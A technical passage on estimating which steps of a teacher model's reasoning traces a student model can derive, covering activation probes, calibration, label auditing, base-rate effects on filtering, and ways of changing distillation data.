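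In all other cases, the score is better for deciding what to sample first. Steps where the student confidently predicts a different number, theorem or operation should come first, because they are the most likely to lie beyond its competence. An improbable step where the student's entropy is high throughout may need only a few samples to show whether the student writes the same thing in other words. Plans always need sampling, because any one of several good plans can be improbable.

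A high average is not enough to skip sampling either. The selection studies measured accuracy after training on whole solutions, and none compared a step's score with how often the student derives that step. The developer therefore has to base any cut-off on steps they have both scored and sampled, using the same student and teacher. A cut-off from one teacher's traces should not be applied to another's, because differences in repetition and step length can change the average even when the student can derive both teachers' steps equally well.

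## Reading competence from the student's internal activations

For every token in the text, each layer of the student model produces an activation (also called a hidden state), which is a list of up to several thousand numbers. The model computes its token probabilities from only the final layer's activation, so the earlier ones may contain information about the student's competence that its output doesn't show. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect this information. It can label every step of a trace from a single pass over the text, using about as much compute as log probability.

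### Self-evaluation: P(True) and P(IK)

The approach grew out of attempts to have models judge themselves. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced two measures. One of them, P(True), is the probability a model gives to its own answer being true. The model answers a question, then a second prompt shows it the question with that answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability it gives to "(A)". The measure needs no training, but without solved examples in the prompt the values were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them helped a lot with short answers and less with long ones.

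P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", predicts whether the model will answer a question correctly before it proposes an answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1. If 20 were right, they put 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" in the training data, so the best possible prediction for that question was two-thirds. They added an output to the model, computed from the activation at the question's last token, and trained it together with the rest of the model. A probe, by contrast, leaves the model frozen, which a competence label requires.

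P(IK) changes with the context, which a label for a reasoning step must do. A 52-billion-parameter model had a P(IK) of 18% for the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. Putting a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%. On school-level word problems, P(IK) generally rose as the prompt included more of a worked solution, although wrong solutions also raised it somewhat.

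### Building a probe for single steps

To apply the same idea to a trace, the developer gives the student the teacher's prefix and records the activation $h_i$ at the last token before step $i$. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, used this position in their study of models' own solutions. The label comes from sampling: if $k_i$ of the student's $K$ next steps match the teacher's, the measured rate is $k_i/K$. A linear probe predicts that rate as

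$$\hat c_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h_i + b)}}$$

and training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise

$$-\sum_i \left[k_i \log \hat c_i + (K-k_i)\log(1-\hat c_i)\right] + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2$$

The sum has the same effect as the repeated copies in P(IK). The last term penalises large weights. The probe needs this penalty because it has one weight for each number in the activation, often 4,096. When there are fewer labelled steps than weights, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels, even random ones.

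The developer has to test the probe on whole problems held out of training, not on held-out steps from the training problems. Steps from one trace share a topic and a difficulty, so a probe trained on steps 1, 2 and 4 would have an unfair advantage on step 3. For this reason, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) divides its questions into five groups and scores each group with a probe trained on the other four. The developer should also choose the layer using only the training problems, because picking the layer that does best on the test problems inflates the result.

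The usual measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose three derivable steps score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two steps that are not derivable score 0.6 and 0.2. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

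Halving all five scores would leave the AUROC unchanged, but the scores could no longer be read as rates. Calibration measures how closely the scores match observed rates. For steps that a calibrated probe scores at about 0.8, the student writes an equivalent step in about 80% of samples. Calibration is often summarized by sorting the predictions into ten groups and averaging the gap between predicted and observed rates. A developer who wants to apply a threshold of 70% needs good calibration as well as a high AUROC.

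The activation before the step depends only on the prefix, so the probe gives the same score whatever the teacher writes next, and more data can't change this. After step 2 of the running example, the teacher might write "$7^{100} \equiv 7^4$" or remark that 7 is a primitive root modulo 13. The student might write the first nearly every time and the second never, but both would get the same score. The probe can only estimate how often the student matches the teacher at places like this one. A probe on the activation at the step's last token, after the student has processed the whole step, can distinguish the two continuations, though it may give high scores to steps that the student recognises but would never write.

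### Predicting failure before it happens

Most probing studies of reasoning try to predict whether the final answer will be right. In *Stop Before You Fail* (September 2025), Zhang, Fu and colleagues made this prediction before the model had written anything. They took the activation at the last token of the question for about 120 competition problems, labelled each problem by whether the model went on to solve it, and trained linear classifiers on 80% of the problems. On the rest, the classifiers were right 97 to 99% of the time for each of four reasoning models.

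Each test set could have held only about 24 problems, and the results were weaker on other material. Classifiers were right 70 to 89% of the time when trained and tested on GSM8K, and 77 to 94% of the time on programming problems. Zhang, Fu and colleagues also trained classifiers on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions, and these identified 90 to 100% of the GSM8K and AIME problems that the models failed. However, that figure covers only failures, so a classifier that labelled every problem unsolvable would score 100%. The researchers acknowledge that the activations may partly reflect how difficult a question is.

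In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on traces for 100 mathematics problems, labelled by whether the final answer was wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, the probe predicted eventual failure from the activation after the first step of the solution with an AUROC of 0.787. A classifier that used only the words of that step reached 0.590. They conclude that the model detects errors that do not show in its text.

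The first-step result is based on 89 traces and has a 95% interval of 0.634 to 0.840, so the advantage over the text could be large or very small. Early prediction also seems to depend on the model. A distilled reasoning model scored 0.686 after its first step. Sun and colleagues, using Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, got only about 0.63 from early steps and up to 0.87 from late ones.

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to improve the model's answers. Shifting the activations away from the "error" direction raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Prompting the model to revise its answers lowered accuracy by 3 points, and revision gained only 1 point even when an oracle identified the wrong answers. Replacing the model's activations with those from a correct solution, or blending the two, did not help, and one version reduced the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy to zero. Yuan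 and colleagues therefore call the signal diagnostic, not causal. The last experiment only weakly supports that conclusion, because transplanting activations may have broken the model. However, a competence label only has to predict, so a signal with no causal role would be sufficient.

In the remaining intervention, which matters more for labelling, they generated 12 solutions to each problem and kept the one that the probe rated least likely to be wrong. This gave 62% accuracy for the 3-billion-parameter model, against 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the probe did slightly worse than a random choice. A probe that could tell good attempts from bad ones at the same problem should have done much better, which suggests that it mostly separated easy problems from hard ones. It did show some ability to separate attempts at the same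 problem. Where the smaller model had both right and wrong attempts, the average error score was 0.48 for the wrong ones and 0.28 for the right ones, though there were only 18 such problems.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, October 2026) comes closest to a step-level test. It had two Qwen3 models complete their own solutions from many points along each trace. It classed a failed trace as a "capability gap" if the success rate never rose above 10%, even when the model started from the problem alone. In other failed traces, the model could still succeed at first, but no longer could after a particular step.

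Their main probe, trained on whether the final answer was right, reached an AUROC of 0.81. But it rated roughly 80% of the 8-billion-parameter model's capability gaps, the cases a developer would most want to find, as more likely right than wrong. They also trained probes to locate the step that ended the model's chances of answering correctly. No single probe did better than a rule that guesses a late step from the length of the trace, even though each step was at least 400 tokens long, which made it much easier to locate than a single line.

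None of these studies trained a probe to predict how often a student writes a teacher's step, and final success is a poor substitute. Just before step 1 of the running example, a perfect probe for derivability would give about zero, but a perfect probe for final success would give about 0.375, because the student sometimes succeeds by listing the powers of 7. On a problem the student can't finish, a success probe would err in the other direction, giving a low score even before an easy line.

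### Knowledge that the student encodes but does not write

The strongest argument for examining the student's activations is that they may encode facts the student almost never writes. In their 2025 study of hidden knowledge, Gekhman and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts that are hard to guess, such as who published a record or whom someone married. Their probe took as input the model's activation after it processed both the question and a candidate answer. They trained the probe mostly on pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, so recognising easy questions would not have helped it.

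In all 12 combinations of model and type of fact, the probe ranked a right answer above a wrong one more often than any of three scores based on the model's output, including P(True). Its average relative advantage over the best output-based score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. Gemma never wrote the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked that answer first. Such cases made up about 7% of questions even when Gekhman and colleagues required the reference answer to have a probability below 1%. Luck may account for some of them. The Volvo question had four wrong candidates, so a random ranking would put the right answer first one time in five.

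Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, question how much of this knowledge is hidden. They asked a very small model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, and it answered yes every time, although half did not. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even on logical structures absent from its training data. But the gap between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" already separated them with an AUROC of 0.887. The "yes" score was always higher, so the model's answer never changed, but moving the cut-off raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage almost disappeared (0.989 against 0.980).

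A badly placed cut-off can't explain the result for facts, because Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question, and moving a cut-off doesn't change how those answers rank. The possibility of a bad cut-off is still a good reason to compute P(True) before building a probe, since P(True) may recover most of the same information.

Whether hidden knowledge should count as competence depends on how fine-tuning uses it. A student that ranks "Volvo Buses" above every alternative has a basis for that answer, so Schulman's worry may not apply. When Gekhman and colleagues let the probe choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, average accuracy was 23.7%. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when they added the right answer wherever the model had failed to produce it. If a developer discards these facts as unknown, the student loses examples that might have taught it to output what it already encodes.

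On the other hand, the student will have to produce the answer without being shown a candidate, and Davidson and colleagues found that models can recognise a fact well before they can produce it. Fine-tuning might also teach the student only that questions about vehicles tend to have manufacturers' names as answers. And the evidence comes from single facts, while the student has to work out a line such as "$7^{100} \equiv 7^4$".

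The second argument seems stronger for the label "derivable in context", because that label records what the student writes. But hidden facts should still be marked separately, since they may be safer to teach than facts the student shows no trace of. A developer could test this by fine-tuning one copy of the student on each kind of fact, then comparing how quickly the copies learn and how many errors they make on other questions.

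### Difficulty, position and wording

A probe can score well by detecting something that only correlates with competence, most obviously problem difficulty. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on activations from competition problems for which they had both the model's success rate and a difficulty rating based on students' results. The probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with difficulty for people, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's success rate. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation with success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as the researchers let the model reason for longer. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports a similar correlation with difficulty for people, up to 0.88.

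A probe that detects only question difficulty would give two students nearly the same labels, even if their abilities differed. Kadavath and colleagues tested for this with two models of equal size trained on different data. On trivia questions that only one model answered correctly, each model's P(IK) was about 6 percentage points higher for the questions it got right than for those the other got right. This small gap is evidence of limited self-knowledge.

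*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) used a stricter test, trying to predict one model's success from another model's activations. Over all questions, this generally worked about as well as using the model's own. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, the model's own activations were about 5% better for factual questions but had no advantage in mathematics. The activations came only from the question, so a difference might still appear partway through a solution. Until someone finds one, a developer who probes mathematical traces should repeat the analysis with another model's activations. If the results are equally good, the developer learns little about this particular student from the labels.

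A probe could also do well just by detecting a step's position, if late steps are usually easier to derive. Sun and colleagues could tell with over 99% accuracy whether a step was the first in the solution from the activation before it, and later steps were nearly as easy to identify. A classifier that receives only the step's position controls for this. Sun and colleagues also trained probes on randomly shuffled labels and got 59% accuracy, so it is better to measure the floor than to assume it is 50%.

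A text-only control shows whether the activations add anything to the words on the page. The baselines differ a good deal between studies:

| Study | What it predicts | Probe | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Fu and colleagues | Final success, from the question | 97–99% accuracy | 56–72% accuracy |
| Yuan and colleagues | Final success, from the first step | 0.787 AUROC | 0.590 AUROC |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues (GPT-OSS-20B) | Success of a majority vote, from the question | 0.64–0.78 AUROC | 0.58–0.68 AUROC |
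| Subhnil and colleagues | Final success, from the reasoning | 0.81 AUROC | 0.77–0.78 AUROC |

Subhnil and colleagues found the smallest advantage, and they also built their baseline most carefully. Their text classifier used 11 features, such as how often the model backtracks, and could combine them non-linearly. A simpler classifier with the same features did worse. Yuan and colleagues compared their probe with a linear classifier based on word frequencies, so part of their larger gap may be due to a weaker baseline.

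In *ROM*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a careful set of controls, although their probe instead detects when a model has already solved a problem and is only repeating itself. The probe was right 85.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% for a classifier that used words and word pairs. A classifier that used only position did no better than chance. Because every solution ends in similar phrases, they also compared the ends of correct and incorrect attempts. A probe could still separate these with an AUROC of 0.87. In the 11 traces where a successful attempt followed a failed one, so that the problem and the style were the same, the AUROC was 0.85.

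### Errors in the labels and new domains

Controls of this kind will not reveal a systematic error in the labels. Suppose the judge that compares the student's samples with the teacher's step tends to reject matches written in words and accept those written as equations. The probe will learn to classify steps in wordy passages as beyond the student's competence. Its AUROC on held-out problems will still look good because the same judge labelled them. Villuri and colleagues found that rule-of-thumb labels for correctness could create a signal that persisted even on other data. The only remedy is to check a sample of the labels by hand.

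A probe may also fail when the subject changes. Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia alone and then on four tasks together, with these AUROCs:

| Test questions | Trained on trivia | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

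Neither version was trained on GSM8K, but the wider training still helped there. Calibration worsened more than ranking did. On story completion, the version trained on trivia gave low scores to nearly every question.

Some probes do worse than guessing on new data. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on a differently structured dataset, so they tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. New probes trained on that dataset reached 0.99, so the information was present in the activations, but in a different direction. How well probes transfer also varies by model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a Llama probe kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common label when tested on other datasets, while Gemma and Qwen probes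 fell below that baseline.

A developer labelling a single dataset can avoid much of this trouble, because the probe only has to work on that dataset. The developer can sample the student's next steps for a few hundred problems, drawn from every topic and every teacher in the data, then train the probe on most of these problems and test it on the rest. If the probe beats the text-only and position-only classifiers on the test problems, the developer can use it to score the remaining traces, and do further sampling mainly on steps whose scores fall near the threshold.

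## Testing how far the labels can be trusted

A probe can at best reproduce the labels it was trained on, and any cut-off that a developer fits to sampled steps has the same limit. There is no independent record of what a student can derive. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) note in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that a fact a model never produces may be absent from its training data, or may be stored in the model where no prompt reaches it.

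For a fixed prefix, temperature and judge, enough samples will give a precise estimate of how often a student writes an equivalent step. More samples can't show whether a different prompt or judge would have changed that rate, or whether a low rate means that the step is beyond the student's competence. Other tests can, but each one misses some kinds of error.

### Repeating the labelling

The easiest test is to label the same steps again with fresh samples. Some labels will change by chance. With 16 samples and a threshold of 70%, a step needs 12 matches to pass. If the student's true match rate is 50%, the step passes 4% of the time, and two runs disagree about 7% of the time. If the true rate is 70%, it passes 45% of the time, and two runs disagree about half the time. Changes near the threshold are normal, but if labels change for steps with rates near 0 or 100%, something other than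 the sampling is unstable, probably the judge.

Raw agreement looks too good when one label is rare. Two labellers that each flag a random 5% of steps as beyond competence will agree on 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, so the random labellers score 0 and perfect agreement scores 1.

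Kim, Gal and colleagues measured how repeatable the labels are on trivia questions. They asked each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and sampling settings, and sorted a model's errors by whether any version produced the right answer. Labels based on ten paraphrases matched those based on all 30 with a kappa of about 0.8. Across sampling settings, a Llama model gave identically worded answers only 34% of the time, but the labels agreed 85% of the time. Short factual answers are easier to compare than steps in a derivation, so labels for steps may well be less stable.

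Log probabilities can vary too. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), the log probabilities from two copies of the same 35-billion-parameter model differed by an average of 0.003 per token. Over 20 tokens, differences of that size change the total probability by about 6% at most, which matters only when the total is close to the threshold.

### Changing the prompt or the judge

Repetition can't reveal an error that occurs every time, so the next test changes the prompt in ways that should make no difference. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* to test six methods of judging whether a model knows the answer to a multiple-choice question. They added spaces or typos, shuffled the options, or put one solved example in the prompt.

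One method asks the model whether its answer is correct. For Mistral 7B, this method gave the same verdict after shuffling on only 63% of questions, yet its overall score for finding knowledge gaps stayed at about 0.50 under such changes. An overall score can stay the same while individual labels change if new errors replace old ones, so a developer has to compare the labels for each step.

The solved example had an even worse effect on a method that asks whether the model needs more information. Of all the questions flagged with or without the example, only 2% were flagged both times. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model was copying the "No" in the example. In other methods, some of the instability came from badly chosen thresholds, sometimes as extreme as 0.98 or 0.01, and some came from the model itself, which often changed its answer when the options were shuffled.

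Reasoning steps have no answer options to shuffle, but prompts for pretrained models often include solved examples. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the quality and length of these examples substantially changed such models' reasoning scores, and that examples can limit how long a model reasons about a hard problem. A student model given short examples may therefore fail a step it could have reached by reasoning for longer.

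Letting the model express doubt had a more limited effect on the labels, changing how it failed but not which questions it could answer. When Kim, Gal and colleagues added an instruction that allowed "I don't know", confident errors that no version corrected fell from 36% to 4% of all errors, and expressions of uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. The share of errors that some version corrected rose only from 62% to 64%.

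They also point out that trying more versions can only move a question out of the "never right" group, so the size of that group is an upper limit on how many questions the model can't answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports, for each model, the share of questions it answers correctly under every wording and the share it answers correctly under at least one. A developer could treat reasoning steps that pass under only some versions as undecided.

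To test a judge, the developer needs steps whose correct labels are already known. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) generated 100 solutions, each with 7 to 10 steps of known validity. Gemini 3.1 judged 94.1% of the steps correctly but found the first unsupported step in only 82.5% of the solutions. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 47.9% and 16.0%. Switching between these judges would change at least 46% of the labels on these steps.

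### Comparing methods on the same steps

Zhao and colleagues also compared the methods with each other and found pairs that gave the same verdict on as few as 7% of questions. Agreement that low mostly means one method flags nearly everything and the other almost nothing. The comparison is fairer if both methods are first set to flag the same share of steps. The most consistent pair agreed on 62 to 89% of questions, perhaps because the two methods work in similar ways. If so, they may also make the same mistakes. Monte Carlo labels and a model judge, which work very differently, marked the same first error in only about 40% of solutions.

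The two methods may measure different properties, so they can disagree without either being wrong. But some pairs of results can't both be correct, and these are the most useful to look for. For example, the true rate at temperature 1 can't be lower than the total probability of the step's exact text. If that probability is 80% and the sampled rate is 20%, there is probably an error in the judge or the sampling settings.

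The success rates of completed solutions before and after a step also set an upper limit on how often the model can produce that step. If the success rates are 30% and 90%, the limit is a third (30/90), so finding the step in 80% of samples would suggest that the judge is accepting steps that are not equivalent.

When a problem has one main route, the success rates of its parts should also multiply to roughly the success rate of the whole. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) split two AIME problems into sub-questions. One model's success rates on the first problem's sub-questions multiplied to 32.8%, and it solved the whole problem 37.5% of the time. On the second problem, another model failed one sub-question in all eight attempts but solved the whole problem once in eight. These results can both hold because eight failures are compatible with a success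 rate of up to 31%, so a zero from eight samples is weak evidence that a model can't answer a sub-question.

### Training the student and testing it again

A step that is beyond the student should stay hard after training that doesn't teach it. SliCK passed a check of this kind, because fine-tuned models still failed nearly all the questions it had labelled Unknown. Reasoning is harder to test because a student can learn a method from one problem and apply it to another. If the student improves after training, the label might have been wrong, or the student might have learned the step.

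Two training runs can distinguish between these explanations. One copy of the student trains on traces that contain the step, and another trains on traces in the same style without it. Both then attempt new problems that need the step, such as $5^{87}$ divided by 17 instead of $7^{100}$ divided by 13.

| After training without the step | After training with the step | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
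| Success | Success | The "beyond" label was wrong, and the student lacked only a format or habit |
| Failure | Success | The label was right, and the student can learn the step |
| Failure | Failure | The label was right, and this training does not teach the step |

Sun, Zhou and colleagues give an example that resembles the first row, although they studied whole problems. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct averaged about 10% on a group of medium-difficulty AIME problems and failed every attempt at half of them. After training on about 1,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, it averaged about 90%. That figure partly reflects how the researchers grouped the problems, since one criterion was how well models trained in this way could solve them. But models trained on traces from a single branch of mathematics also reached about 90%, whichever branch it was, given at least 500 traces of normal or greater length. The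 original model probably already knew most of the necessary mathematics and learned from the traces to reason at length. Before training, a labeller could easily have marked many of the steps missing from its attempts as beyond its competence.

*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (Patel, 2026) had better-matched test problems, because fixed programs generated all nine kinds of puzzle in its dataset. Training raised the student's accuracy from 8% to 68% on puzzles about rules for changing strings of bits. On cryptarithms, where symbols stand for unknown digits and the operations are also hidden, accuracy began at 0.3% and never exceeded 7%, even though Patel tried eleven ways of writing the traces, reinforcement learning, and training on the model's own solutions. Both kinds of puzzle would have received the same label if they had been labeled by their low success rates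 before training.

In Patel's audit of single lines, the student trained on the cryptarithm traces got the arithmetic right on 97 to 100% of lines, but its decisions to keep or reject a candidate were right only 16 to 57% of the time. In one trace it worked out that 6 × 4 ends in 4, which was the digit it needed, and then wrote that nothing matched. When Patel revealed which digit each symbol stood for, accuracy on the same puzzles rose from 3% to 57%. The calculation and the decision on each line need separate labels.

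### Using models with known training content

A developer can also run a labelling method on a model whose training data is fully known. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems with two to ten operations. In 128 attempts, these models could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost none with 15 to 20. A program checked every step against the graph that had generated the problem.

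A sound labelling method should label more steps as beyond the student as problems grow past ten operations. But the graph doesn't show which steps those are, because the student has been trained on every operation and the difficulty lies in combining them. Withholding a whole kind of content gives a clearer test. Zhang, Neubig and Yue also varied how often a second type of setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, appeared in pretraining. Later reinforcement learning did not carry over to that setting when it made up 0.1% of the data or less, but did when it made up 1%. If a student has never been trained on a type of problem, the method should label the steps specific to it as "beyond".

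For facts, *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) searched the entire pretraining data of a family of small open models for the answers to about 14,000 questions. When the answer was not found in the data, a model with 1.9 billion parameters got only 0.8 to 1.5% of the questions right. When it was found, models of 1.9 to 2.2 billion parameters still got only 11 to 25% right by exact match. So if a fact is absent from the training data, a method that labels it as known is probably wrong. Finding a fact in the data is much weaker evidence that a label of "unknown" is wrong, because models often get such questions wrong too. *LMEnt* (2025) provides similar models, with every mention of a person, place or thing marked in the training text. Neither resource shows whether a student can derive a line of reasoning that nobody has written before.

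### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a labeller that does well on these tests can be a poor filter if few steps are beyond the student. Suppose a trace has 100 steps, five of them beyond the student, and the labeller is right 90% of the time on both kinds. On average it flags 4.5 of the five and 9.5 of the other 95. That makes 14 flags, of which only 32% are true. In general, if a share $\pi$ of steps is beyond the student, and the labeller is right on a share $s$ of those and a share $t$ of the derivable ones, the share of true flags is

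$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)(1-t)}$$

The consequences are worse if one flag removes the whole trace. A trace of $n$ derivable steps survives with probability $t^n$, assuming independent errors. The table keeps accuracy on steps beyond the student at 90% and varies the accuracy on derivable ones:

| Accuracy on derivable steps | Flags in the example trace | True flags | Fully derivable 100-step traces that survive |
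|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14.0 | 32% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 9.3 | 49% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 5.5 | 83% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 4.6 | 98% | 90% |

The base rate could be lower than 5%. In the dataset that Li, Huang and colleagues used, 3.57% of 3.17 million steps were labelled wrong, based on 16 completions per step. Those labels concern correctness, but if steps beyond the model's competence were equally rare, only a quarter of the 90% labeller's flags would be true.

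A developer should choose the threshold by the share of flags expected to be true, not by AUROC, which doesn't depend on the base rate. Accuracy on derivable steps matters most, so borderline steps should stay unflagged or go to a second check. If an independent check with the same 90% accuracy reviews only the 14 flagged steps, about five flags remain, and 81% of them are true, but the two checks together find only four of the five steps that should be flagged. Asking the same judge again would help less, because it would repeat many of its mistakes.

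Acting on single steps also does less damage than removing whole traces. Even with the weakest labeller in the table, excluding every flagged step from the example would remove only 10% of the derivable steps. If the developer has to act on whole traces, several flags are better evidence than one. If the labeller is 99% accurate on derivable steps, removing traces with at least four flags would discard about 2% of fully derivable traces and 97% of traces like the example. It would also keep 93% of the traces that contain only one step beyond the student.

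Real errors tend to cluster, since a judge that misreads one wordy step will probably misread others in the same trace. More derivable traces would then survive than the table suggests, but the filter would systematically remove traces written in one style.

### Errors that remain however many samples you take

An equivalence judge that rejects valid paraphrases causes this problem. If a student always gets a step right but uses words instead of symbols in 40% of its samples, a judge that rejects those samples will score the step at 60%, below a threshold of 70%. More samples only make the developer more confident in the wrong label. The remedy is to test the judge on steps that a person has deliberately reworded. It should accept "the fourth power of 7 is 9 more than a multiple of 13" as equivalent to "$7^4 \equiv 9$", and reject the same sentence with 8 in place of 9.

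Memorised solutions cause the opposite error. If the problem and its published solution were in the student's pretraining data, the teacher's prefix may prompt the student to recite the next line. Sampling, log probability and completed solutions could then all indicate competence. Competence can rest on remembering Fermat's theorem, but not on remembering that this particular problem continues with "$100 = 12 \times 8 + 4$".

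Changing the numbers helps to show whether a student can work out a step or is reciting it. For $5^{87}$ modulo 17, the four steps become $5^{16} \equiv 1$, $87 = 16 \times 5 + 7$, $5^{87} \equiv 5^7$ and $5^7 \equiv 10$. A student that writes the original second step in 15 of 16 samples but the new one in only three was probably reciting. The developer should try several variants, because new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

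Labels also go out of date as the student learns. In *Tailoring the Curriculum*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether updating them helps. They scored each trace by its quality, its difficulty for the student and the student's current ability, then trained on the top 12.5%. Scoring the traces again before every pass through the data, instead of choosing them once, raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 66.4% to 69.0% on MATH and from 75.6% to 79.2% on GSM8K.

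Huang and colleagues acknowledge that fresher scores may not explain the whole gain, because reselecting traces also gives the student more variety. When they chose traces by difficulty alone, updating the selection lowered accuracy on two of five tasks. Rescoring all the data added about 53% to the training time, and they estimate that this would fall to about 10.6% if only the best fifth of the data were eligible. Their scores apply to whole traces, and labels for single steps would take far longer to renew.

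Further training can also make "within competence" labels wrong. In the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, 50 passes through Unknown facts lowered accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions to 55.8%, from 95.6% at the best stopping point. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, the AIME score of a model trained on repeated solutions to 575 problems fell from 73.7% to 11.0% after further instruction tuning, while that of a model trained on 4,441 problems rose from 72.9% to 78.0%. The first model had begun to give very short responses, so its lower score may reflect a change in how much it reasoned more than a loss of underlying ability. Either way, labels from before the instruction tuning would no longer describe what it writes.

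### A protocol for auditing the labels

A developer can carry out most of these checks on a few hundred problems, drawn from every topic and teacher in the data:

1. Label the sample twice with fresh student outputs. Report kappa, and investigate any step far from the threshold whose label changes.
2. Give the judge reworded correct steps and subtly false ones, and measure how often it gets each kind wrong.
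3. Label the sample again with a different prompt and a different judge, and compare the labels step by step.
4. Compare the sampled rates with log probabilities and completed solutions, looking for impossible combinations.
5. Have people read the student's outputs for random flagged and unflagged steps. To show with 95% confidence that the labeller flags fewer than 1% of derivable steps, they need about 300 confirmed derivable steps with no flag among them.
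6. Estimate how many steps are beyond the student, calculate the share of true flags and the share of good traces that would survive, and only then choose a threshold.
7. Change the numbers in some of the problems and withdraw any "within competence" label that depends on the original ones.
8. Train two small copies of the student, one with the flagged kind of step and one without, and test both on new problems.
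9. Label a fixed part of the sample again at each saved version of the student, and renew the full set when many of those labels have changed.

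## Using the labels to filter or change training data

Once the labels have passed an audit, the developer has to decide what to do about each step marked as beyond the student. One choice is to keep it, since some of that material may be worth teaching. The alternatives change the training data to different degrees:

| Treatment | Effect on the data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the trace | The student never trains on it | Loses every other step, often from a hard problem |
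| Leave the step out of the loss | The step stays visible, but the student doesn't practise writing it | The student still lacks the step when it works alone |
| Choose another trace | Another correct solution takes its place | Several solutions per problem |
| Insert the missing steps | Smaller inferences lead up to the flagged step | A longer trace, with new steps to label |
| Rewrite from the student's draft | The teacher corrects the student's own attempt | Teacher time, and errors that survive from the draft |
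| Admit uncertainty | The trace states what the student can't establish | Later steps may need rewriting |

### What each treatment costs

Dropping every trace that contains a flagged step can discard many good traces, even with an accurate labeller. A labeller that is right about 99% of derivable steps would still discard 63% of fully derivable 100-step traces. Losing correct traces can also lower the student's accuracy. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* compared students trained on every problem their teacher had solved with students trained only on problems that a second teacher had also solved. The restriction lowered average accuracy across 15 reasoning tasks by 1.8 to 3.6 percentage points. That filter did not depend on the student, but a competence filter would probably also remove hard problems most often.

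Leaving a step out of the loss means giving it a weight of zero:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i w_i \log p_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}), \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s_i \text{ has a flag} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the example of $7^{100}$ divided by 13, the student would practise dividing 100 by 12 after reading that $7^{12} \equiv 1$, but it wouldn't practise recalling Fermat's theorem. It may never use what it learned from the later steps, because a new problem won't come with the theorem supplied. Deleting the text that states the theorem is worse, because the student then trains on "$7^{100} \equiv 7^4$" with nothing to support it, which is a larger leap than before.

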